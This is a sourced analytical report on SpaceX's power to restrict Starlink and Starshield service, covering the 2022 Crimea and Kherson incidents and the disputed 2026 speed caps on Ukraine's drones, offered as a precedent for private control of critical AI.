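# Private control of satellite networks as a precedent for private control of critical AI

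## How states came to depend on one company's satellites

Starlink is a satellite internet service owned and run by the American rocket company SpaceX, which launched the first satellites in 2019. By the end of September 2026, Starlink had 11,100 satellites in orbit and 13.6 million subscribers, according to Telecompaper's *SpaceX Q3 revenues nearly triple on AI business expansion, Starlink growth*. Its customers include households, airlines, shipping lines, governments and armies. Ukraine uses it to steer many of its drones. They all rely on a network that one company, under one founder, can restrict remotely. Customers are starting to depend in a similar way on the most capable AI systems, which a few companies train and mostly rent out over the internet. Starlink provides several years of evidence about how such an arrangement works under strain.

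### From dish to ground station

A satellite in geostationary orbit, roughly 36,000 km up, can send a signal to nearly a third of the globe, but the distance delays every message. The delay is much shorter for satellites in low Earth orbit, which Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026) puts at below 2,000 km. Most of Starlink's satellites fly 500 to 600 km up. Each low-orbit satellite covers only a small area and soon passes over the horizon, so steady service takes a large fleet. A fleet that one operator runs as a single network is called a constellation.

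Users connect through a terminal, which consists of a dish and a modem. *Starfield* (2026), a paper on the design of satellite networks, describes a unit the size of a pizza box that tracks several satellites at once. Each satellite can serve a few thousand users at a time. It sends their traffic down to one of more than 100 ground stations, large sites that connect the constellation to the internet. Satellites can also pass data to each other by laser before sending it down, which is how a dish in mid-ocean gets a connection. SpaceX reports having over 23,000 of these lasers in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing.

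Customers have almost no control over the route their traffic takes. They cannot choose the ground station, and SpaceX tells them only that the network uses the best path available. Outside researchers have had to work out the rest from timing measurements. *Software-Defined Internet Integration of Satellite Networks (SDISN)* (2026) draws on several such studies to infer that SpaceX computes all paths centrally and loads them onto the satellites on a fixed schedule, with the whole network reconfiguring every 15 seconds. *Starfield* describes a larger role for the dish, which picks the best satellite in view but has no part in the routing beyond that first hop.

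### Refusing service by place, speed or identity

SpaceX designs and makes the terminals, and it ties each subscription to a particular terminal or group of terminals. A terminal can also calculate its position. The UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Starlink to End Access to ‘Starlink PNT’ Service* (2026) puts the accuracy at about 20 metres, even when someone is jamming or faking satellite navigation signals. (SpaceX was then about to stop users from reading this position from their own terminals.) An operator that can identify a terminal and track its position can also calculate its speed, and can make service depend on the terminal's identity, position or speed.

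Starlink's customer support pages show that SpaceX routinely refuses service to terminals based on their location, speed or identity. The listed device alerts include "geo fenced", "disabled unsupported country" and "disabled no service in ocean", which indicate refusals by location. A location boundary set in software is called a geofence. "Disabled moving too fast" indicates a speed cap, which disconnects any terminal travelling above a set speed. "Disabled account" and "disabled no active service line" indicate refusals by identity. An operator can also reverse the identity check and serve only terminals on an approved register, called an allow-list. Another alert, "disabled unknown location", suggests that hiding a dish's position does not get around a geofence.

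Most of these controls have ordinary commercial uses. Notebookcheck reported that SpaceX capped standard plans at 160 km/h (100 mph) to steer aircraft owners towards more expensive flight subscriptions, and that it blocked use in motion altogether on a $5 monthly plan after travellers began using it on the road. Starlink also has an alert for dishes that have stayed too long outside their registered country. A restriction that matters in war can therefore rely on controls that already exist. Altman (2026), in *Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin*, reported that Ukraine said SpaceX had imposed the same 100 mph limit on its military terminals in November 2026, and that the company denied it.

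The operator can apply any of these controls remotely by changing an entry in its own software. The network rewrites its routes every 15 seconds, so there is little technical reason for the change to take more than minutes. This is an inference from the design, and no one outside SpaceX seems to have measured how long a cutoff takes. Remote cutoffs themselves are well documented. In October 2025, according to *Starlink disconnects users in Myanmar* (Forrester, 2025), SpaceX disconnected some 2,500 users in Myanmar, where it had no authorised service and smugglers had brought in the dishes. The company said that it follows local law and acts when it finds breaches of its usage policy. The episode also shows a weakness in controlling access by identity, because SpaceX can recognise a terminal but the person using it may not be the person who bought it.

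### Eleven thousand satellites

Starlink has grown fast, with little competition. It had about 10.3 million subscribers in 164 countries and other markets at the end of March 2026, twice as many as a year before, and added more than three million in the following six months. OneWeb, a rival owned by France's Eutelsat, has a little over 600 satellites, according to Outlook Business' *SpaceX is going public but without Starlink there is no story*. Phenomenal World reported in July that Starlink accounted for about 65% of all active satellites in low orbit.

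SpaceX's lead in satellites comes from its rockets. In *Outsourcing the final frontier*, Marcuzzi and Terzi (2026) attribute this lead to solving a chicken-and-egg problem. A reusable rocket pays for itself only if it flies often, but for decades launches were too expensive to attract enough customers. SpaceX created that demand itself by building a constellation that needed hundreds of launches. In 2025, 72% of its launches carried its own Starlink satellites. Each flight made the next one cheaper, and SpaceX's share of the mass launched into orbit worldwide rose from under 10% in 2014 to nearly 80% in 2025.

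Satellites wear out, and SpaceX puts the useful life of its own at three to five years. A competitor therefore has to keep buying launches to replace its satellites, in a market that SpaceX dominates. OneWeb, one of those competitors, is a SpaceX launch customer.

Military use is harder to measure than consumer use because SpaceX's prospectus excludes customers with directly negotiated contracts from its definition of a subscriber. A defence ministry with its own agreement would not appear in the millions above. Revenue gives a better idea. US government agencies accounted for a fifth of SpaceX's revenue of roughly $18.7 billion in 2025, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026), and the share would probably be higher without the AI and social media businesses that SpaceX has since absorbed. That fifth includes rocket launches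 as well as communications. For satellite services, Outlook Business cites a $537 million contract with the US Department of Defense that runs through 2027. Abroad, Ukraine has fitted Starlink terminals to air, sea and land drones, while the governments of the Philippines, Jamaica and Ecuador use Starlink to connect remote places.

SpaceX told investors that its business customers often take Starlink as a backup and later make it their main connection, which suggests how dependence builds. It also said that no business customer worth more than $750,000 a year has chosen to leave since 2023, although all of them may cancel at any time. SpaceX has every reason to present this as proof of quality, and it may well be, but customers would also stay if they had no alternative.

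### Starlink and Starshield

Starshield is SpaceX's service for governments and armed forces. The company built it on Starlink's technology, factories and rockets, and uses it to offer Earth observation, secure communications, and room on its satellites for a government's own instruments. Washington Technology lists target tracking, optical and radio reconnaissance, and early missile warning among Starshield's military functions. Starlink already encrypts traffic end to end, and Starshield adds stronger cryptography that meets military requirements. Olena Tregub, who heads Ukraine's Independent Anti-Corruption Commission, told the Associated Press that Starshield also offers higher speeds and better connections, and that civilians cannot get it.

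An army that moves from Starlink to Starshield gains stronger encryption, better performance and perhaps a firmer contract. The encryption protects its messages from anyone who intercepts them, but it doesn't guarantee that they will go through, because SpaceX still operates the network and can cut off service.

### A weapon sold and a service kept

Arms makers have always had influence over the governments that buy from them, but they have seldom had a say in how a weapon is used after delivery. Sharon Weinberger, editor-in-chief of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, made the comparison in Newsweek's *Tech bros already control us, now they want to control our wars* (2026): "Nobody has to call the CEO of Lockheed Martin" to ask whether its jets are available for bombing Iran. The government has paid for the jets, and its own commanders decide where they fly. Satellite service is a subscription,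 and "subscriptions come with a landlord", as the technology analyst Daniel Newman told the magazine. The army buys a dish, but the dish is useless without a network that the supplier continues to run.

Depending on a satellite operator differs in degree from depending on an aircraft maker. A modern fighter needs spare parts and software updates, which its maker or the maker's government can withhold. An air force that loses its supply of parts can usually keep flying for a while and use that time to find another source or change its plans, but a unit that loses its satellite link in the middle of an operation doesn't have that time.

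Weinberger attributes the change to private investors, who can now pay for technologies that once only a state could afford. A company may therefore offer customers a finished network and have its own ideas about how they should use it. Newman thinks suppliers may set limits, as long as they write them into the contract before the first terminal ships and do not change them once a mission is under way.

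A discretionary cutoff is a refusal, withdrawal or weakening of service that the supplier chooses and that no court, law or fault requires. Court-ordered blocks and breakdowns therefore don't count. The Myanmar case is borderline, since SpaceX had no authorised service in the country and cited the law as well as its own policy. Solar storms also degrade Starlink connections, especially at high latitudes, according to measurements reviewed in *CosmicDancePro* (2026), so a soldier with a failing link can't immediately tell whether the cause is a storm or a decision by SpaceX.

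### Power over the conditions

A supplier in this position can have influence without threatening anyone. The political economist Susan Strange distinguished relational power, the ability to make others do what they would rather not, from structural power, the ability to shape the conditions under which others must act. She traced structural power to security, production, finance and knowledge. Marcuzzi and Terzi argue that SpaceX holds a commanding position in all four because it controls access to orbit, learns from every launch, attracts capital for further investment, and runs communications that armies need. They think the United States can try to win SpaceX's cooperation but cannot compel it.

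That last claim probably goes too far. Marcuzzi and Terzi cite a 2025 quarrel in which President Trump threatened to cancel SpaceX's government contracts and Elon Musk, its founder and chief executive, threatened to retire the Dragon capsule that carries American astronauts to the International Space Station. Each man had something the other needed. Washington is also SpaceX's biggest known source of public money, and they themselves recommend using procurement as leverage. Ukraine is in a much weaker position. Poland pays for Ukraine's service, so Kyiv cannot even threaten to stop paying.

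Weaponised interdependence is a related idea, from a 2019 article by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can exploit it by monitoring what passes through or by cutting off an adversary. International payment systems are the standard example. Starlink is also a hub, and it is under American jurisdiction. But Farrell and Newman were writing about governments that use companies as instruments, whereas SpaceX can cut off service on its own initiative and has a leader with his own views on foreign policy. A foreign army that loses service may therefore not know whether Washington or SpaceX made the choice.

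AI raises the same difficulty. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. SpaceX became one in February 2026, when it took over xAI, the maker of the Grok models. AI is critical if its sudden loss by a government, army or essential service would cause serious harm.

Whether the service comes from orbit or from a data centre, three questions bring out what matters in any restriction.

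- **How dependent was the user?** The answer lies in what stopped working, what else was available, and how long a switch would have taken. A subscriber count says little about it.
- **Who could decide?** The candidates include the company's leader, its staff, its home government and whoever pays the bill. The person with the technical means may differ from the person with the legal right.
- **Who could hold that person to account?** A court, a regulator, a legislature or a large customer might do so. Shareholders are a poor bet at SpaceX, where the prospectus gave Musk about 82% of the votes after the listing.

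## Ukraine, 2022: service refused near Crimea and withdrawn around Kherson

In September 2022, Elon Musk reportedly restricted Ukraine's use of Starlink in two places, and later accounts often confuse the two incidents. Musk has confirmed that he refused a request to provide coverage near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Reuters reported that he also ordered engineers to cut coverage that soldiers were already using around Kherson, but its sources were anonymous and SpaceX disputes the report.

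By then the Ukrainian army had relied on Starlink for about seven months. Its previous satellite system, run by the American company Viasat, had been knocked out as the invasion began by a cyberattack that Western officials blame on Russia. Mykhailo Fedorov, a deputy prime minister, asked Musk for help on Twitter, and ten hours later Musk announced that Starlink was active. Artillery crews soon used it to watch live drone video. Soldiers told The New York Times, in a 2023 report carried by the Deccan Herald, that this cut the time between finding a target and hitting it from nearly 20 minutes to about one.

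### The raid on Sevastopol

The SBU, Ukraine's security service, planned to send a few unmanned boats full of explosives into Sevastopol, the Crimean port where Russia kept its Black Sea Fleet. Operators in Kyiv steered the boats through Starlink terminals. The connection failed on the way, and the boats never reached the fleet.

Walter Isaacson, Musk's biographer, published the first detailed account a year later. He wrote that Musk had secretly told his engineers that night to turn off coverage within 100 km of the Crimean coast, and that the boats "lost connectivity and washed ashore harmlessly" (quoted in Snopes, 2023). Musk objected the same day, posting that "SpaceX did not deactivate anything" because the regions in question had never been active (quoted in Fortune, 2023). He said he had refused an emergency request to switch on Starlink as far as Sevastopol.

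Isaacson then corrected himself twice (Hetzner, 2023, *Elon Musk’s biography author Walter Isaacson is already forced to correct one*). He first wrote that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed coverage reached Crimea. A day later he added that he had misunderstood when Musk set the policy. Musk now told him he had set it before the night of the attack, and that the Ukrainians had not known about it.

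Accounts still conflict on whether there was ever coverage near Crimea. According to the Washington Post's correction, quoted by The Daily Wire, Musk disabled coverage there before the attack began, which implies that it had existed. Ivan Lukashevych, the SBU general who led the raid, also thinks it had. He told Shuster (*Elon Musk Moves Against the Russians in Ukraine*, 2026) that two of his agents had earlier taken a terminal on a commercial ship from Constanta in Romania to Poti in Georgia, and that it worked all the way past Crimea. During the raid, the leading boat lost its link as it rounded the peninsula's western tip. Lukashevych sent two more to the same spot, and both lost their links when they crossed the same line.

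A geofence almost certainly explains why the boats failed one after another at a fixed line, but the agents' test doesn't show when SpaceX imposed it. The direct route between the two ports passes roughly 100 km south of Crimea, so the ship may have stayed outside the boundary for the whole trip.

### Escalation or sanctions

Musk has given two reasons for refusing, the risk of escalation and American sanctions. He told Fedorov at the time that Ukraine was "going too far and inviting strategic defeat", according to *'How am I in this war?'* (Lyngaas, 2023). He later wrote that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". A few days after Isaacson's excerpt appeared, Musk added that the sanctions prohibited service in Crimea without government permission. He said he would have switched it on if President Biden had directed him to, but no directive came.

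The refusal was not a discretionary cutoff if the law required it. A presidential order of December 2014 banned certain transactions with Crimea, and five months before the raid the US Treasury's sanctions office reissued the rules implementing that order (OFAC, 2022). The law firm Greenberg Traurig described a 2015 licence that exempted services for email, messaging and social networking, subject to restrictions. The licence was meant to keep personal communication open, and it is hard to see how it could have covered an armed boat. Snopes asked the Treasury whether sanctions would have barred Starlink from Crimea but had received no reply when it published.

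So Musk may well have been right about the law. But his message to Fedorov was about strategy, and the legal explanation came a year later, during a public row.

### The order to cut coverage at Kherson

The Kherson order became public only in July 2025, in a Reuters investigation that Insurance Journal (2025) republished. Three people familiar with the order said Musk gave it to Michael Nicolls, a senior Starlink engineer in SpaceX's California offices. "We have to do this," Nicolls told colleagues, according to one of them. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals, and the cells marking coverage went dark on the company's internal map. The cut also affected other territory that Russia had seized, including part of Donetsk province. One source dated it to 30 September 2022, and the other two remembered only that it was around then.

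During a Ukrainian counteroffensive, drones watching Russian positions lost their connection, and long-range artillery units that used Starlink to aim struggled to hit their targets. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces blamed the blackout for the army's failure to surround a Russian position at Beryslav, a town east of Kherson city. Taras Tymochko, a signals specialist in the region, recalled an outage of several hours, while Maryna Tsirkun, a drone expert, said hers lasted several days. The journalist Ronan Farrow, who interviewed soldiers and officials about blackouts in the south that autumn, heard of commanders driving to the front to reach their units. He said in Fresh Air's *Ronan Farrow says Elon Musk has become an 'arbiter' of the war* that some of them believed the blackouts had caused deaths, but he avoided giving a number. Ukraine retook Beryslav and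 Kherson by November, so the cutoff seems to have delayed the advance without stopping it.

SpaceX called the Reuters report "inaccurate" but did not identify any error, and Musk did not respond to Reuters. Four months earlier, he had promised that Starlink "will never turn off its terminals", in a post quoted by Zadorozhnyy in *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*.

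A more innocent explanation for at least some of the blackouts is that soldiers moving into occupied territory lost their connection at an existing boundary, without anyone switching anything off that day. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Musk used geofences to limit service along the front, and that these caused trouble when Ukrainian troops advanced on cities such as Kherson. Tsirkun's recollection that the signal failed as troops pushed forward would fit this explanation. Fedorov told the newspaper that SpaceX responded "very promptly" when he asked it to restore service.

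The two versions differ over how far coverage had extended beforehand. Reuters' three sources said it had reached Ukraine's pre-invasion border with Russia, in which case the troops lost a service they had been using. Other evidence makes a deliberate order more plausible. On 7 October, Musk told Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, that he feared Ukraine would use Starlink in offensives to regain territory. In February 2023, Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, said the company had taken steps to prevent offensive use, but did not say what they were. SpaceX's record of which cells were active would show which version is correct.

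### The nuclear risk

Reuters' sources believed that Musk acted out of fear that Ukrainian advances would provoke a Russian nuclear strike. In late September 2022, American intelligence saw a 50% chance that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine surrounded 30,000 Russian troops in Kherson, according to Bob Woodward's book *War*, as summarised in ABC News' *US scrambled to urge Putin not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine*. The cutoff reportedly spoiled an encirclement in the same region. Musk had spent weeks in private conversations with administration officials, who told him of their concern.

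The Biden administration had the same intelligence and responded differently. Biden warned Putin of "catastrophic consequences", the US defense secretary gave Russia's defense minister a similar warning, and Biden asked China's president to help deter Moscow. Washington also withheld certain weapons from Ukraine and restricted the use of others, so it did not regard limiting help as wrong in itself. But it could combine those limits with threats and diplomacy, whereas Musk could do little except switch the service off. Voters could also remove the people responsible for Washington's decisions. Russia lost Kherson without using a nuclear weapon, but that doesn't prove the risk was small.

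### Refusing a service and taking it away

A private company has good reasons to keep out of a war. Shotwell said SpaceX had donated Starlink for purposes such as keeping hospitals and banks running, and the Ukrainians then put it on drones to attack Russian ships. "It's wrong to pay for military drone strikes," she said, as quoted in the EurAsian Times. American arms usually reach foreign armies through a government programme, so officials make the decision and take responsibility for it. Starlink's terms of service, quoted in the Libertarian Institute's *Musk Comes Under Fire for Preventing Ukraine Attack on Russia*, say it is not intended for use with weapons. SpaceX also had reason to worry about its satellites, because Russia told the United Nations in September 2022 that "quasi-civilian infrastructure" in space could become a legitimate target.

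This is a fairly strong defence of what Musk did near Crimea, where Ukraine wanted him to do something new within hours to make a particular attack possible. It works less well for Kherson, where soldiers were using Starlink to talk to each other, watch the front and direct artillery, as they had for months. Espreso's *Violation of U.S. sanctions* reports that Musk has written that military communications are fine and that he objects to explicit acts of war. Some of the artillery use might count as an explicit act of war, but the cutoff reportedly ended all of these uses at once.

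Withdrawing a service is usually worse than refusing it because people have come to rely on it. A unit that has never had a satellite link brings other radios or stays within range of its commanders. The common law has a similar rule for rescue. A bystander usually has no duty to help a stranger, but someone who begins a rescue can be liable if abandoning it leaves the victim worse off. By the same reasoning, SpaceX was free to stop supporting Ukrainian offensives if it gave the army enough warning to find another way to communicate.

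The Crimea refusal looks worse than the word "refusal" suggests, because SpaceX had not told the Ukrainians where coverage stopped. They found out when their boats lost connection, so for the operators in Kyiv the undisclosed boundary had the same effect as a cutoff. The consequences were milder than at Kherson, because nobody was aboard the boats, whereas the troops at Kherson were within range of Russian guns.

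Ukrainian officials rejected the idea that refusing service was neutral. Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to President Zelenskyy, said that the surviving ships later fired Kalibr cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities, killing civilians. He was right that refusing did harm, but by that reasoning a supplier would have to support any attack that might save lives. The stronger objection concerns who made the decision. Musk said he would have followed a presidential directive, thereby accepting that an elected government should have the last word on such a question. Yet he seems to have settled the Kherson question alone. When Ukrainian officials called the Pentagon in a panic during the outage, their American counterparts could offer few explanations.

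### From donations to a contract

Copp (2023) notes in *Can Elon Musk be trusted to provide Starlink internet service in combat?* that the US military had no contract with SpaceX for Ukraine when Musk refused the Crimea request. Ukraine's terminals came from many sources. SpaceX donated some, the American aid agency USAID supplied others through a deal with the company, and Poland eventually bought about 25,000 and paid for their subscriptions. A donor can generally stop giving, while subscribers could hold SpaceX to their contracts. If those contracts excluded use in weapons, however, an army would have had little to enforce.

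Even the paid service was precarious. In late 2022 SpaceX disconnected about 1,300 terminals bought through a British supplier, after Ukraine could not afford the monthly fee of $2,500 per terminal, or $3.25 million in total. The company had already asked the Pentagon to take over the funding, at an estimated cost of nearly $400 million a year. Kahl called Musk on 7 October partly to ask for time to arrange this. Musk then announced that SpaceX would keep serving Ukraine for free. Isaacson wrote that Shotwell was furious because the Pentagon had a cheque for $145 million ready for her.

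The Pentagon confirmed on 1 June 2023 that it had hired SpaceX to serve Ukraine, but withheld the price, dates and terms (Albon, 2023). Two people familiar with the deal told The New York Times that it covered 400 to 500 new terminals and let the Pentagon decide where in Ukraine they worked. According to Isaacson, Musk gave up control of some terminals because he wanted to be rid of the responsibility (Militarnyi, *SpaceX relinquishes control of ‘Ukrainian’ Starlink terminals to Pentagon*).

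If these accounts are right, the contract moved the most sensitive decisions from a company to the US government rather than Ukraine's. But it gave the Pentagon control over only about 1% of the more than 42,000 terminals Ukraine had at the time. That September, Frank Kendall, then US Air Force secretary, told reporters that the US military could not rely on a commercial system in wartime without assurances that it would be available.

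Ukraine still depended on Musk's permission after the contract. When Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region in August 2024, commanders found that their terminals stopped working at the border. According to Fortune (2026), there was a scare over Starlink during the 2025 minerals talks with Washington, and in the summer of 2026 Zelenskyy asked Trump to help persuade Musk to let Ukraine use the network to guide strikes inside Russia.

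## Ukraine, October and November 2026: slowdowns that nobody admitted ordering

At the start of 2026, SpaceX restricted Starlink in Ukraine at Ukraine's own request. Russian forces had obtained smuggled terminals and begun mounting them on attack drones, which made the drones steerable in flight and hard to jam. In early February Mykhailo Fedorov, by then defence minister, agreed with the company on a speed cap as a stopgap against the drones, followed by an allow-list. Ukrainian soldiers, businesses and households registered their terminals, and SpaceX cut off the rest. Russian military bloggers soon complained that units along the front had lost their links. Ukraine retook some ground in the south that month, and some analysts gave the cutoff part of the credit, though its effect is hard to separate from everything else happening at the front.

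SpaceX was using the same power as in 2022, but this time Ukraine's government had asked it to, helped compile the register and told people how to stay connected. Kyiv still didn't control the network, because it could supply names for the register but only SpaceX could enforce or lift it. Eight months later, a speed cap affected Ukraine's own drones.

### The cap of 14 October

By then Ukraine used SpaceX's commercial Starlink service for battlefield communications and logistics, and used Starshield to control reconnaissance drones and the interceptors that shoot down Russian drones. Ukraine gets Starshield through an agreement with the US government, according to *Zelensky says Musk-owned satellite system throttled again* (Ravid, 2026).

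Overnight on 13–14 October, Starshield terminals mounted on anything moving fast began to lose their connection. The next day, a person in Ukraine's defence ministry said the terminals were working in motion again, but only up to 160 km/h, according to *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The cap lasted until 24 October, when President Zelenskyy announced that both services were back to their earlier speeds. He credited the media attention, according to NV's *SpaceX blames Starshield speed limits in Ukraine on ‘technical issue’* (2026).

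A limit of 160 km/h affects aircraft but not command posts or trucks. The Shahed, the propeller-driven attack drone that Russia launches in large numbers, cruises at roughly 180 km/h, and the newer jet-powered versions are much faster. An interceptor that loses its link at 160 km/h can't catch either in a chase. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Elon Musk Ordered Ukraine Starlink Slowdown* (2026), reported that the cap made some interceptors and offensive drones "virtually useless".

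The cap was therefore a poor way to stop only Ukrainian attacks, because it singled out drones by speed, and an interceptor defending a city may fly as fast as a drone sent to bomb a depot. In a letter to the US defense secretary, DeLauro and McCollum (2026), two senior Democrats on the House Appropriations Committee, wrote that the cap had disrupted systems that protect civilians while Russia was increasing its attacks. They cited United Nations figures of more than 2,500 civilians killed in Ukraine since January, with casualties in September 85% higher than a year before. Those figures do not show how many people died because of the slowdown, and no one seems to have published an estimate.

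The slowdown came during a quarrel between Washington and Kyiv over oil. Ukraine had been attacking Russian refineries, and President Trump blamed the attacks for high energy prices just before the midterm elections, though experts told Reuters that the war with Iran was the main cause. At a meeting in Miami on 9 October, Trump's envoys told Ukrainian officials that Washington was frustrated by the strikes. They also defended a deal under which Russia would supply diesel to the United States and other markets. In the following days, American officials threatened to stop warning Ukraine of Russian missile launches, and Trump called for Zelenskyy's removal.

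This gave the White House a motive, and Musk may have shared it, since The Wall Street Journal reported that both men were angry about the refinery attacks. But the cap could have done little to stop those attacks directly. Ukraine relied on Starshield over its own territory, including Russian-occupied areas, and was still asking that summer for permission to use SpaceX's network inside Russia. If the refinery attacks were the reason, the slowdown was a way to pressure Kyiv.

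### Who gave the order

In public, the people who could have ordered the slowdown named someone else or said that nobody had ordered it. Mollman (2026) collects several of these statements in *Elon Musk's SpaceX faces funding threat over Ukraine satellite dispute*. Others appear in Meduza's *Did Trump know Musk was about to restrict Ukraine’s military Starlink service?* (2026) and h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026).

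| Date in October | Speaker | Explanation | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Musk | The US government owns and controls Starshield systems, so the military and ultimately the president decide any limits | Mollman |
| 15 | A senior US official | The president never made such a request | The Straits Times |
| 15–16 | The White House | It was a "technical malfunction" | h.ua |
| 16 | Trump | He gave no such order and did not know who had | Meduza |
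| 17 | Marco Rubio, secretary of state | Nobody ordered it; "It sort of happened" | Mollman |
| 24 | Musk | Ukraine had broken the terms of commercial Starlink by using it for drone strikes, and SpaceX had closed that "loophole" the week before | Mollman |

Trump also told reporters that he did not think Musk was responsible for the slowdowns. But Vice President JD Vance hinted that the White House had coordinated with Musk, according to the Associated Press' *Pentagon watchdog tells lawmakers it won't investigate Starlink slowdowns to Ukraine* (2026). The Pentagon, Starshield's biggest customer, declined to answer questions.

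Several of these statements are narrower than they sound. The senior official's denial covered only the president, and the White House did not respond when Reuters asked whether anyone else there had made the request. Rubio did rule out an order from anyone, but he also believed service was already back, a week before Ukraine said it was. Musk explained who has the authority to limit Starshield but did not say who had used that authority.

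Musk's claim about ownership also seems to be wrong for Ukraine's service. SpaceX sells two things under the Starshield name. One is dedicated satellites, which the Pentagon has bought for uses including missile warning and a spy constellation, and which the government owns. The other is service over the commercial Starlink satellites, which SpaceX owns and operates, and this is what Ukraine uses. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, drew this distinction in a letter to Musk. Himes (2026) wrote that the government had purchased the service under a contract, and that the use of commercial satellites in no way authorised SpaceX to change it unilaterally.

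The reports that name a decision-maker all rely on anonymous sources. Reuters attributed the order to the White House, citing two US officials and a Western official briefed on the matter. They said Pentagon leaders received a message that Ukraine's service needed to be slowed, but did not say who made the decision or carried it out. A senior Ukrainian official separately told Reuters that Kyiv called Washington for an explanation and heard that it was a White House decision.

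Five days later The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk had given the order. Some officials told the paper that he had acted alone, while another source said that he had first spoken to several senior members of the administration, including Trump. As the uproar grew, SpaceX asked the White House to agree on a statement that they had coordinated. CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say*, published the same day as the Journal's report, also attributed the restrictions to a decision by Musk. Four sources told Britain's Telegraph that Musk took Trump a proposal to limit speeds, and one of them said that Trump agreed.

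Anonymous officials have interests too, since people in the administration gain if Musk is blamed. Mollman notes a CNN report that SpaceX executives and defence officials had privately told lawmakers that the original decision came from the White House. That evidence is weaker because SpaceX is one of the two suspects and gains if the White House is blamed.

The accounts fit together best if Musk proposed the cap and someone in the White House approved it or passed it on to the Pentagon. That would explain why some sources saw a White House order and others saw Musk's decision. Musk could have acted alone only if Reuters' sources mistook a message about his decision for an instruction.

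An accident is also possible. Musk's post of 24 October is the closest anyone has come to an admission, and it places a deliberate change to commercial Starlink at about the time Starshield slowed down. The two services share satellites, so a restriction meant for one could conceivably have affected the other. Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Zelenskyy on defence technology, doubted Musk's explanation because existing limits already prevented Ukraine from using commercial Starlink for medium- and long-range strikes. An accident also would not explain why officials in Washington told Kyiv that the slowdown was a decision, or why a fault would take ten days to fix when lives depended on it.

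These uncertainties determine whether the October slowdown counts as a discretionary cutoff. It does if Musk chose to slow the service, even with Trump's approval. If the government instead used a contractual right to limit a service it was paying for, the slowdown was, like the intelligence threats, an example of American pressure on an ally, applied through SpaceX.

### The second slowdown

The cap came back within three weeks. On 12 November Zelenskyy said that units along the whole front and in occupied territory had been losing their connection above 161 km/h for several days. An official told Ravid that the restrictions affected 10% of missions on the first day and 50% on the second, and that all of them failed on the third. The last figure presumably covers only missions that needed to fly faster than the cap. Rob Lee, a military analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, told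 Altman that strike drones were still flying but had to go more slowly, so the Russians were shooting more of them down. He thought it was too early to judge the wider effect. Beskrestnov reported that the helicopters tracking Shaheds and the aircraft that intercept them were having communication problems again.

Zelenskyy said that some Russian strikes had already got through because interceptors could not reach their targets in time. He also objected to a limit that applied in occupied areas, saying it amounted to partly recognising that those areas were not Ukraine's.

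SpaceX told journalists that nothing had changed, but it told the Ukrainian government that there was a technical issue, according to Denys Sienik, Ukraine's chargé d'affaires in Washington, as NV reports. Both statements could be true if SpaceX meant that it had changed nothing deliberately. For instance, someone at SpaceX might have restored October's settings by mistake during an update. If the update reached terminals in stages, that could explain the rising share of failures. This is speculation, but SpaceX could have settled the question by describing the fault. Sienik said that five days into the restrictions, Kyiv had received no further explanation.

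The timing again made Ukrainians suspicious. Senior officials told the Financial Times that Washington might have slowed the service to put pressure on Kyiv during talks with Russia in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November. Trump's envoys met Vladimir Putin at the Kremlin on the 12th. The timing is suggestive, but it is weaker evidence than there is for the October slowdown, because several people with knowledge of that decision described it to reporters.

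### Looking for someone to answer

Kyiv depended on others to find out what had happened. Its diplomats called the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon on 14 and 15 October. A week later they were still waiting for an answer from the Pentagon or SpaceX, Raufoglu reports in *Ukraine Still Awaiting US Answers On Starlink Restrictions As Lawmakers Demand Probe*.

Mike Turner, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, called for a congressional investigation. Kevin Cramer, a Republican senator, also supported one but warned that the cause might be technical. Four Republican and five Democratic senators asked the Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog, to find out whether any US official had directed, approved or known in advance about the changes. Their request also covered the sharing of intelligence and missile warnings.

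On 27 October the inspector general, Platte Moring, declined to investigate the disruptions. ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026) reports that his office first recommended that the senators ask the Pentagon's under secretary for policy. The under secretary's office replied that the disruptions were a contractual matter, better suited to the Air Force and the Space Force, which oversee the SpaceX contract. Moring then gave the senators that answer, and a spokeswoman said his office might reconsider if new information emerged.

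The refusal has some justification. A Pentagon watchdog can't investigate the president's staff, who would be the most important witnesses if the order came from the White House. But the senators had also asked about defence officials, whom it can investigate, and an inspector general can subpoena a contractor's records. Calling the matter contractual doesn't do much to justify the refusal either, because anyone applying the contract would first need to know whether the customer asked for a change or the supplier made it without asking. The Air Force, which is now said to be the right place to ask, did not immediately respond to the Associated Press.

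The lawmakers who pressed hardest for an answer had little power to compel one. DeLauro and McCollum asked the defense secretary to report within thirty days who had authorised the restrictions and under what authority. That period ended on 18 November, and two days later Himes was still asking SpaceX whether it had acted alone or at a government official's direction. His staff had requested a briefing several times without a substantive response. He also asked which areas of Ukraine had service, because he understood that SpaceX had only partly restored it.

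Two Democratic senators, Jeanne Shaheen and Chris Coons, gave Musk until 30 November to confirm that SpaceX had kept all its records of the cuts, according to YAC News' *Senate Democrats demand Elon Musk preserve SpaceX records* (2026). Those records could settle most of the dispute. Either someone changed a setting or a faulty update did, and the company's logs and messages ought to show which and, if it was a person, who gave the instructions.

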